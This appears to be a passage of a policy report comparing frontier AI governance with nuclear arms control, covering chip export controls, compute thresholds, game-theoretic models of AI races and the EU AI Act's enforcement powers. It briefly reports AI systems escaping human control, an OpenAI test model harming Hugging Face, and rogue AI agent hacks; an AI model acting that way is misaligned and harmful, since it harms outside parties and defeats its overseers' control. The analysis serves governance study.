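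Belfield (2024) gives the best reply in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. He accepts that a trained model is intangible but points out that training one takes expensive equipment and a lot of electricity. He also finds the chip supply chain more concentrated than the nuclear one. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between six and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. A country cannot rely on stockpiled chips for long, because new chips soon make old ones uncompetitive. The controls could also be narrow, since the most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips.

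Some of Horowitz and Kahn's objections would also count against the nuclear regime, which they treat as a success of its kind. A. Q. Khan's smuggling did not make nuclear export controls useless. Natural uranium is not especially rare, but enriching it or making plutonium in a reactor is hard, so nuclear scarcity also depends on machines and skills that other countries can eventually copy.

The objection about algorithms is much harder to answer, and Belfield largely concedes it. He assumes that progress will continue to depend mainly on more compute, and says the case for his proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly.

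As long as chips remain scarce, regional rules could be stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, but only in regions that supply something AI developers need. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have most of the power that comes from supplying them. Europe could therefore influence frontier AI through the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, independently of the AI Act.

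### Four institutions built on access to chips

Belfield describes four institutions that could govern frontier AI, each of which uses access to chips as an incentive to take part.

- Domestic regulation would require companies to notify their government before a very large training run. Over time this could grow into risk assessments, audits of data centres, and official approval before training or release.
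- An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would set common standards, check compliance and help spread the benefits of AI.
- A Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the export rules of the NPT, would bar members from selling large quantities of the most advanced chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and leading companies would carry out frontier training at jointly funded sites. The model here is the programme that produced the F-35 fighter, in which allies share the cost and Washington makes most of the decisions.

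Belfield uses seven criteria to compare the allied partnership with two other ways of organising frontier development, private projects and a purely national one. The criteria are whether a project would be legitimate, secure, safe, non-adversarial, peaceful, hard to misuse and feasible. He does not score the four institutions against each other. He ranks the partnership first on five criteria, second to a national project on security, and last on feasibility. Private projects rank first only on feasibility, mainly because they already exist. The rankings are his own judgements, and he says researchers have reached no consensus.

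Belfield thinks the agency would probably consist of US allies, and he calls a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. His version of the NPT would therefore start without one of the two leading powers, whereas both superpowers backed the actual treaty. He argues that a Secure Chips Agreement would at least give China a way to regain chips that export controls already deny it. But China would have to accept inspections under standards written by its rivals, much as the Soviet Union would have had to under the Baruch Plan.

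### Can training compute play the part of fissile material?

The IAEA's "significant quantity" of uranium has a basis in physics because a self-sustaining chain reaction needs a certain mass of material. Lawmakers wanted a similar number for AI and chose training compute, which regulators can estimate before training starts, whereas a model's abilities often become clear only afterwards. California's law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk.

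Such a number can quickly go out of date. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some of them set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), and Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had already used less compute than its predecessor in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, as Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports.

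IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss capable models if regulators use nothing else. He said relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers' models. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because Anthropic believes it trains its models more efficiently.

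Even a lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 3 × 10²⁶ operations today and better algorithms cut the requirement by two-thirds each year. After one year it takes 10²⁶ operations, after two years about 3.3 × 10²⁵, and after four years less than 4 × 10²⁴, which is below the European threshold. The amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink at a comparable rate.

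How much this matters depends on what the threshold is for. If it decides which models a regulator examines, lawmakers can lower it or add a test of what the model can do, though they will catch more harmless models. A threshold meant to keep a capability out of a country's reach is harder to fix. About 25,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, running at a realistic speed, could complete 10²⁶ operations in four months while drawing less than 50 megawatts. Belfield had expected the largest training runs of 2030 to need tens of millions of such chips and five gigawatts. An export ban or inspection system that could stop a project that large might easily miss one a hundredth the size.

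In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong commenter backslashN saw the disclosure as bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring compute. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of the Claude models and that the strongest probably used more. He guessed that one of them, Fable 5.0, took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods could match it with about 10²⁶. He thought compute limits could still work if the most dangerous capabilities appear only in the largest models, but nobody yet knows whether they do.

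A frontier developer also needs many more chips to run experiments and serve customers than it needs for a single training run. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. So chips can still play a role similar to that of fissile material, but regulators would do better to count all the chips a developer controls than the operations in one run. This would cover organisations trying to advance the frontier, but not a smaller group that only wants to reproduce last year's results.

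OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a different measure, perplexity, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It measures how well a model can predict the next piece of text after pretraining, so it reflects better algorithms as well as more hardware. Kaplan objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, a later stage in which developers reward a model for doing tasks well. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining result but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan favours a combination of measures, including tests of finished models and assessments by evaluators with access to a company's internal work. That would give a fuller picture, but it requires much more access than a foreign regulator usually has.

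### What outsiders can detect and copy

Nuclear work leaves traces that inspectors can detect, such as particles of enriched uranium on a swab from a factory wall. Chips give off nothing like this. Satellites can easily spot a large data centre, but their images do not show whether the machines inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

Belfield describes some technical remedies, such as having a monitor send coded challenges to random chips. A chip that failed to answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run, and the delay in its answer could also reveal whether someone had moved it to another country. Most such methods need the cooperation of the chip's maker or owner. One region can demand that from companies within its reach, but it cannot send inspectors to a data centre in Beijing. Regional rules are therefore weaker for AI than for nuclear technology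 on detectability, because even a region that suspects a dangerous AI project abroad will find it hard to prove.

AI is also harder to control than nuclear weapons because it is easier to copy. Someone who steals the plans for a bomb still has to make the plutonium, but someone who steals a model's trained parameters needs only enough chips to run it. Developers can also copy without stealing anything, by reading published research or by training their own models on the answers of a rival's model, which is called distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them so closely.

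Finished models spread quickly too. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models' share of traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers use many companies' models, rose from a small minority in February 2026 to a majority by September. Yang points out that nuclear arsenals belong to a few states, are kept in known places and are controlled through chains of command, while most AI risk is not like this.

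Still, followers who depend on copying will also slow down if a rule slows the developers they copy. A regulator whose rules cover the leading companies can therefore slow developers it could never regulate directly, but other regulators gain little from this effect.

### Private owners and civilian customers

Researchers often cite private ownership as a reason nuclear controls would not suit AI. The NPT binds governments, which own the arsenals, but an AI treaty would have to work through companies. Private ownership is an advantage, though, for a single region trying to regulate AI. A European regulator can fine an American company and order it to withdraw a product, whereas no Mexican court could have fined the Soviet Union for its missiles. A developer that spends $10 billion a quarter on computing also needs paying customers in as many countries as possible, so it has a reason to follow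 a region's rules rather than leave its market.

The advantage would shrink if governments took over frontier development. In Belfield's proposed partnership, the training sites would be in the United States, and American security agencies would protect them. A European regulator would find it much harder to question the project's staff than a private company's. The regulator might also have little to withhold, since the project's military value alone could justify its cost.

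AI's civilian value makes regional rules stronger over products but weaker over development. AI is useful in nearly every industry, while nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. A region can use access to its many AI customers as a bargaining tool, but AI's usefulness also makes it harder to limit development. When Sweden gave up its plans for a bomb, it could still build nuclear power stations, whereas a country that stopped frontier training to avoid the danger might also lose new medicines and software.

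Horowitz and Kahn add that the value of AI is continuous. A slightly worse model is only slightly less useful, whereas even one old bomb can transform a country's position. This should make modest safety requirements easier for companies to accept, because complying would reduce performance only a little. But it also means there is no obvious threshold for regulation, so any threshold lawmakers choose will look arbitrary to the companies just above it.

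### Who would an accident hurt?

A nuclear arsenal is dangerous mainly to other countries, which is why governments want one. It also poses some risk to its owner, because a country that starts a nuclear war can expect retaliation and because accidents happen. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, neither of which exploded. But a warhead does nothing until someone fires or mishandles it. An AI system that escaped human control could act by itself, and its developer's computers and country would probably be the first within its reach.

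A country that stays out of an AI agreement still has a selfish reason for restraint, even without inspections or sanctions, if it believes it could lose control of what it builds. France and China had no comparable reason to limit their arsenals while they stayed out of the NPT. For rules that major powers have not accepted, this is the most important difference between AI and nuclear technology.

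The strength of this reason depends on how likely the country thinks the disaster is. Suppose a project would bring the country 10 units of benefit and losing control would do it 1,000 units of harm. On self-interest alone, the country should stop if it puts the chance of losing control above 1%, so a government that puts the chance at 0.1% will go ahead.

A government that considers only its own country's losses would also accept more risk than the rest of the world would want. The United States has about 4% of the world's people, so if a disaster harmed everyone equally, the total loss would be about 24 times the American loss. Someone who counted everyone's losses would stop the same project at about a 0.04% chance of disaster. A company may be more willing to take risks than its government, because its owners can lose no more than they invested, however many other people are harmed.

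Governments do not agree on how likely loss of control is, and Hatz notes that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to settle the question. In 2024 Belfield saw remarkable agreement among the main states that frontier AI could threaten national security, and he expected tests of new models to supply firmer evidence. Little joint action has followed. When Trump and Xi met in Washington in September 2026, they endorsed a formal dialogue on AI, and the United States proposed that each side notify the other of serious incidents. Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel so far amounts to an open line between the US Treasury secretary and a Chinese vice-premier. Regional rules are weaker for AI than for nuclear technology in this respect, because fewer outsiders already share the fear behind them.

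A region can still require developers within its reach to test their models and report accidents, and it can publish the findings. Strong evidence that developers cannot control their systems would matter to the Chinese and US governments whether or not they respect European law. Latin America's ban on nuclear weapons had no such effect because the superpowers learned nothing new from it about their own bombs.

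Fear of an accident will not restrain everyone. A government that builds AI for cyberattacks expects the harm to fall on its enemies. Small accidents can also harm others while leaving the developer almost unharmed. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face had no part in the OpenAI test that harmed it, and that it went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible.

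Even people who take loss of control seriously may fear a rival more. Kaplan writes that developers must not let AI systems improve themselves without human oversight, because researchers are so uncertain about keeping them under control. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, holds that democracies can slow down only by the length of their companies' lead over China's. If they slow down further, he expects Chinese projects to pull ahead.

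## When does restraint by one side lower the risk for everyone?

Amodei fears that Chinese projects would pull ahead if their rivals slowed down. How the other side responds to restraint can matter as much as the restraint itself.

### Restraint and displacement in numbers

Suppose, with invented figures, that three blocs each have a 2% chance per year of causing a global catastrophe. The total risk is one minus the product of their chances of avoiding it:

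1 − (0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98) = 5.88%

If one bloc halves its risk to 1%, the total falls to 4.92%. If the other two then hurry and their risks rise to 2.5% each, the total goes back up to 5.89%. If instead all three adopt a rule that cuts each risk to 1.5%, the total is 4.43%. The milder rule for all three lowers the total more than the strict rule for one, even if the other two don't react to the strict rule.

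Displacement, meaning a rise in the other blocs' risk, can happen even if no company relocates. Customers and investors may turn to a restrained developer's rivals, who then see a chance to overtake it. Displacement can also be partial. If the other two blocs rise only to 2.2% each, the total is 5.31%, and the world keeps about 60% of the benefit. Anyone who opposes a regional rule because of displacement has to show that it would be large.

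Rivals may also slow down, both because they have less to copy and because a developer can slow down without falling behind if its closest competitor has done so. If the risk from each of the other two blocs falls to 1.8%, the total risk is 4.53%, almost as low as under the common rule.

The formula assumes the three risks are independent, which they probably aren't. Developers that all rely on the same flawed safety method could fail together. In the extreme case, where all three blocs fail in exactly the same circumstances, the total risk is 2%, and restraint by one bloc would not lower it because the other two would still fail.

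### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, describes an AI race in two main ways. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt or coordination game, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. The invented scores below show how small the difference between the two games can be.

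| Outcome | Score in a prisoner's dilemma | Score in a trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides hold back | 3 | 3 |
| This side races alone | 4 | 2 |
| Both sides race | 1 | 1 |
| This side holds back alone | 0 | 0 |

Changing only the score for racing alone leads to different policies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little because each government gains by breaking it. An agreement needs penalties that bring the score for racing alone below 3, and a country that holds back by itself just gives its rival a score of 4.

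In a trust dilemma, neither side wants to cheat, so they mainly need to reassure each other. With these scores, a government should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do so. If the rival can see this restraint, it may hold back too. But in both games, a government gets its worst result when it holds back and its rival races.

### From careless teams to worried states

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) began the formal study of AI races. In its model, several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is 0 if they do not care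 who wins and 1 if a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

If no team knows how capable any team is, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where e is enmity and n is the number of teams, or zero if µ is larger than en. With µ = 1 and full enmity (e = 1), the chance is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the risk to zero. More teams make the race more dangerous because each is less likely to win, and so has less to lose by cutting corners.

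The same formula implies that if one of three teams leaves the race, the risk falls from 67% to 50%. But a team that stays in and takes more care than its rivals is likely to lose to one that takes less.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that information can make things worse. In their 2013 model, if two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts corners to stay in front. By contrast, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep adjusting their speed, and finds that restraint is harder to sustain if each can hide its internal progress for a while. The results differ largely because teams in the 2013 model choose only once, so they can't check whether a rival is still holding back. Real developers can react to one another, which strengthens the case for openness.

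The 2013 model assumes that a disaster is never worse for a team than a hated rival's victory. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) drop that assumption. They consider a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, AI that vastly outperforms humans at nearly all mental tasks. The usual case for racing is that superintelligence would give the first state to have it a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and care most about their survival.

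Katzke and Futerman accept these premises and argue that they make racing self-defeating. A rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may attack before the project is finished. A system strong enough to defeat any army would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. Even a controlled system would give a few people enough power to end democracy at home. Informed states therefore face a trust dilemma, in which each should prefer that nobody build such a system and would race only if it expected the other side to.

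The paper's own example shows how the race could still happen. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if they build one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if they don't. If they consider Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control, they will go ahead. They would hold back if they put the chance of China building one below 10%, so they need some trust that China will hold back, but not certainty.

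The argument applies to only part of the competition that regional rules address. Katzke and Futerman say that if AI improves military power gradually, other states can keep up and no one gains a decisive advantage. Ordinary rivalry over better products and somewhat better weapons could then continue without the shared fear that makes restraint attractive.

### How bad must the danger be?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the American think tank RAND, reduces the choice between the two games to one comparison. Two countries can develop AI that matches people at most tasks, either at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. The first to succeed receives A and the other receives B. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x, below one half, of being first. If either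 accelerates, both bear an expected cost c.

The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a trust dilemma if it is smaller. Suppose the winner gets 100 (A), the loser gets 40 (B), and a careful country has a 20% chance (x) of beating a hasty one. Accelerating alone adds 0.3 × 60 = 18 to a country's expected gain. If the shared cost (c) is 10, both will accelerate. If it is 25, mutual caution is stable, but so is mutual acceleration.

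In this model, both countries face the full danger if either one accelerates, so one-sided restraint doesn't reduce it at all. Abraham and colleagues note that the result could change if two accelerating countries were more dangerous than one. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper, Root (2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. He also finds that adding the risk of a global disaster can make cooperation possible.

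Hunter Ash argues in *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, that deterrence fails unless the chance of disaster is well above 50%. Ash reasons that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, whereas building a superintelligence and "firing" it are the same act, and that a country that held back could not retaliate after its rival succeeded.

In the post's reply, the crossover between the two games depends on how bad disaster is compared with how good winning is. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, a 10% chance of disaster is enough to make the race a trust dilemma. If it is 99 times as bad, a 1% chance is enough. How bad it would be to lose the race doesn't affect the crossover.

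Ash's worry still affects how much trust the two sides need. With a 20% chance of disaster and the nine-to-one ratio, the post's payoffs imply that a country should hold back when it is at least 44% sure that its rival will, if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be 71% sure. So even when a race is a trust dilemma, the fear of losing can keep both sides racing.

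### Four possible worlds

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a model with two states and four variables to work out when a pause would serve a state's own interest. Most of them are philosophers at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

- The capability gap is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. It is zero if the two are level.
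- The winner's advantage ranges from 0, if the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, if the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled AI falls on both states. A cost of 3 means that disaster is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
- Technological uncertainty concerns whether anyone can build superintelligence and what it would take. When it is high, neither a lead nor a sprint makes victory much more likely.

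Each state either pauses or races. A state that races gains speed, but if it wins, it has a 15% chance of losing control of the AI it built. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys in which 38% to 51% of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

In a winner-takes-all race between two equal states, with low uncertainty (0.1) and a cost of 3, each state wins half the time if both pause, for an expected payoff of 0.5. A state that races while its rival pauses wins 82% of the time, but the risk of disaster lowers its expected payoff to 0.33, so a state prefers to pause if its rival does. If its rival races, the expected payoff is −0.19 for pausing and −0.03 for racing, so it prefers to race.

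Each state therefore has two thresholds. Above the lower one, it will pause if its rival pauses. Above the higher one, it will pause even if its rival races. The formulas in the paper give these costs for equal states:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (0.7) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
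| Winner takes all, higher uncertainty (0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Roussel and colleagues use such thresholds to describe four worlds. In "Preemption", which includes the prisoner's dilemma, the cost is below both states' lower thresholds and both race. In "Trust", both would pause together but neither would pause alone. In "Safe Harmony", the danger is so great that pausing is best for both. In "Subversion", the states are unequal. The leader pauses because it fears disaster and expects to win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a chance to catch up.

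The model's "pause" is less than a moratorium because it still ends with one state building superintelligence. In the model, that state has no chance of losing control because it took every precaution. If careful development also carried some risk, a mutual pause would be worth less than the model implies. The modeled race also stops once one state wins, although Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that a losing state might still build its own system.

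### What a lone pause achieves

The same formulas show how much a pause by only one state reduces the risk. If both states race, the chance of disaster is 15%. If one of two equal states pauses in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, the chance falls only to 12.3%, because the state still racing will probably win.

The result is very different when one state has a clear lead. Suppose the leader would win 88% of the time if both raced. If it pauses and the laggard doesn't, the chance of disaster falls to 5.7%, because the careful leader still wins more often than not. If the laggard pauses and the leader doesn't, the chance is 14.6%, almost the same as before. The leader's pause can also persuade the laggard to stop, but only if the laggard considers disaster at least 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. If it considers disaster only twice as bad, for example, it keeps racing.

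Companies may respond differently from states. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing developers during the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. Each developer gets the full reward for arriving early but considers only its own share of the danger it creates. In the model, they get through this period in 18 months, while a common limit on research would extend it to 69 months. If one developer adopts the slower pace alone, the others also slow down, but not as much, so the risk falls by less than it would under the common limit.

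Gan's result is evidence against the idea that rivals always speed up to exploit restraint, though their response depends on how the prize for winning works. The direction of the effect is more useful than its size, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

### Does the danger have to be real, or only believed?

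Governments act on the danger they perceive. If two rival governments both underestimate the danger of AI, they may race and expose everyone to the real risk. If both believe in a danger that doesn't exist, they will hold back and give up benefits without making anyone safer.

When two equal states differ in how much they fear a disaster, the less worried one determines whether they race. Suppose that, in the earlier example, one government puts the harm from a disaster at 3 and the other at 1. The less worried government will race whatever the other does. The more worried one will then race too, because 3 is far below the 8.9 at which it would pause alone. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries assess the dangers and rewards in the same way, and say that differing perceptions would change the result.

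Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of uncontrolled AI is rising. They point to a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, which drew more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration on AI risk by 28 countries later that year, and the government safety institutes that followed. They also cite President Biden's executive order on AI safety, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Most of their evidence dates from 2023 and 2024.

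In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) think that China does not yet appear determined to race to build superintelligence, so an American sprint to build it first could provoke China to race. If they are right about China, the United States would give up less by holding back than models of two determined racers imply. They recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with others, but they expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it.

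Warnings may also affect behaviour less than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a repeated race in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps with a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices raised the player's chance of a setback, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

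Players facing a maximum risk of 90% did not choose the unsafe option significantly less often than those facing 60%. Players were more likely to choose it after their opponent had done so, and when they were falling behind. This suggests that people often respond to restraint with restraint, but that a rival who is falling behind is hard to reassure. The results are weak evidence of how governments would behave, because the players risked only their own payoff and the analysis of opponents' choices was not planned in advance.

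### A regulator with nothing to race

The models of a race between states omit the EU's role as a regulator, because the EU cannot win the race and its pausing would not matter. They also treat each state as a single actor, so "the United States" chooses a speed and American companies follow. In practice, European rules apply to American companies, which may want to comply even if their government objects.

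To include such a regulator, a model would have to separate developers from their governments and let the regulator set conditions for sale, check compliance and punish breaches. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) does some of this. Its developers pay extra to make safe products. Its regulators gain when people adopt AI, and they can punish unsafe developers they catch. The model would still need a rival power outside the regulator's reach and a way for developers to leave. *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), which models users, developers and regulators, acknowledges that companies may relocate to avoid burdensome rules but does not include relocation in its model.

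*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models two companies, one that builds an AI model and another that adapts it. In this setup, a weak minimum standard can leave the product less safe than no standard at all. A better standard can benefit both companies because each knows that the other must meet it, but regulating only one of them does not achieve the full gain.

In another invented example, a developer must choose between following a European safety rule and leaving the European market, which is worth 15 to it. Following the rule costs 4 and delays the developer's work enough to lower its chance of winning the race by three percentage points. If winning is worth 200, the delay costs another 6, for a total of 10, so the developer complies. If winning is worth 500, the delay costs 15, for a total of 19, so it leaves.

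The company might also stay and cheat. If the regulator catches 30% of breaches and fines the company 20 each time, cheating costs the company 6 on average, which is less than it would pay to comply in either case.

Unlike a pause by a leading power, a rule on sales applies equally to American and Chinese companies that sell in Europe, so it need not help either country overtake the other. It does favour developers that sell nothing there. The regulator can also keep more companies in its market by choosing rules that hardly slow them down. In the invented example, a rule that lowered the chance of winning by only half a percentage point would cost 6.5 even when winning was worth 500, so the company would comply rather than leave.

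Requiring developers to devote more computing power to safety may reduce the danger less than limiting the pace of research. In Gan's model, raising the share of computing power that every developer devotes to safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. A common limit on the pace of research lowers it to 4%.

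## What can the European Union legally demand of developers based elsewhere?

The EU hosts few frontier developers, but it can set conditions for any company that wants European customers. Article 2 of the AI Act applies the rules for general-purpose AI models to every provider that places such a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. A provider is a company that develops a model, or has one developed, and markets it under its own name.

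### How a foreign model comes under the Act

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company places a model on the market when it first makes the model available in the EU, whether through an app, a cloud service, a download or an interface that lets other companies' software use it. A provider based outside the EU must usually appoint a representative in the EU before placing a model on the market.

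A model can also reach Europe through someone else's product. Suppose a German company builds an American model into software that it sells in the EU. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*, the American developer counts as the model's provider unless it has explicitly ruled out use in the EU, in which case the German company becomes the provider and takes on the duties.

The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that threshold or learning that a model will pass it, though it may argue that the model is less capable than expected for that much compute. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced models, so the EU can cover strong models that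 need less training compute because of better algorithms.

The threshold covers more than its designers wanted. Prović (2025) estimated in *From Code to Compliance* that about 33 models exceeded it in mid-2025, while the experts who wrote the EU's guidance for such models had 5 to 15 companies in mind.

### What providers of these models must do

Providers must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must protect each model and the machines it runs on against theft and misuse. They must also report any serious incident without undue delay to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

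The Act concerns risks "at Union level", but this hardly limits how it applies to catastrophic risk, since the worst harms would reach Europe even if they began elsewhere.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its rules for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants. According to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not roll back anything already in force, so the duties for frontier models remain.

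### The Code of Practice and its signatories

The Act leaves many details open, such as how thoroughly a company must test a model. The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, fills in some of them. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last of which applies only to models with systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety chapter must write down in advance how much risk it will accept. It then assesses the model at set points during development and, depending on how the results compare with those limits, goes ahead, adds safeguards or stops. It must also give the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release and, in some circumstances, bring in outside evaluators.

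Each company largely sets its own limits, so the Code does not set one level of acceptable risk for the whole industry. Prović, who works at the AI Office, notes that the Code resembles the safety policies that OpenAI and Anthropic had already adopted. Its main contribution is to connect such policies to a law with penalties. It does little for employees who want to report a breach, since it relies on an existing EU whistleblower directive that probably would not protect staff in the United States.

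Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed the Code, according to Soares (2026) in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Soares names no Chinese developer among the signatories.

The Act still applies to Meta even though it refused to sign the Code. A company that does not sign has to show the Commission that it meets the same legal duties in some other way, and it can expect closer scrutiny. Signing does not prove that a company keeps its commitments.

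### The powers in the order of their use

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It says in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* that it still prefers to begin with informal technical talks. If those fail, it can go further:

1. It can request documents and information. A provider that ignores the request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine.
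2. It can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so.
3. It can require the provider to comply with its duties or reduce a particular risk.
4. It can restrict the model's availability in the EU, or have the provider withdraw or recall it.
5. It can fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The European Commission has unusually broad power to evaluate AI models. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets evaluators request access to a model's trained parameters, its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. They may request all the access that the company's own employees have, and can make the company turn off logs of the evaluators' activity. The Commission can't force its way into a data centre in California, so it depends on the company's cooperation. But a company that refuses can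 face a fine and risks losing European sales.

The Commission does not have to take the steps one at a time. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the provider has broken the Act and that serious damage could follow. Before fining a provider, it must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply.

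Losing the EU market would probably hurt the largest companies more than a fine. A developer with a turnover of $40 billion a year would face a maximum fine of $1.2 billion, which equals about 11 days of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

All of this requires staff who understand frontier models. Soares reports that the AI Office has 145 employees, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed adding 38 staff, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The advocacy group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

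### What the Commission has done since August 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their July incidents before making them public, according to officials cited in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The European Parliament's lead member on AI apparently was not told in advance, and complained of learning about the OpenAI case from a blog.

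The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. On 26 August, Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that a Commission spokesman had confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The legal site Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but that is after Borak's report.

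One set of requests concerned safety and security, including how companies use outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. The other set went to companies that had not published the required summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but the news site Arab 48 reported that Chinese companies were among them. A request to a Chinese company is a small sign of the Act's reach. It shows that the Commission believes it has authority over the company, but not that the company will answer.

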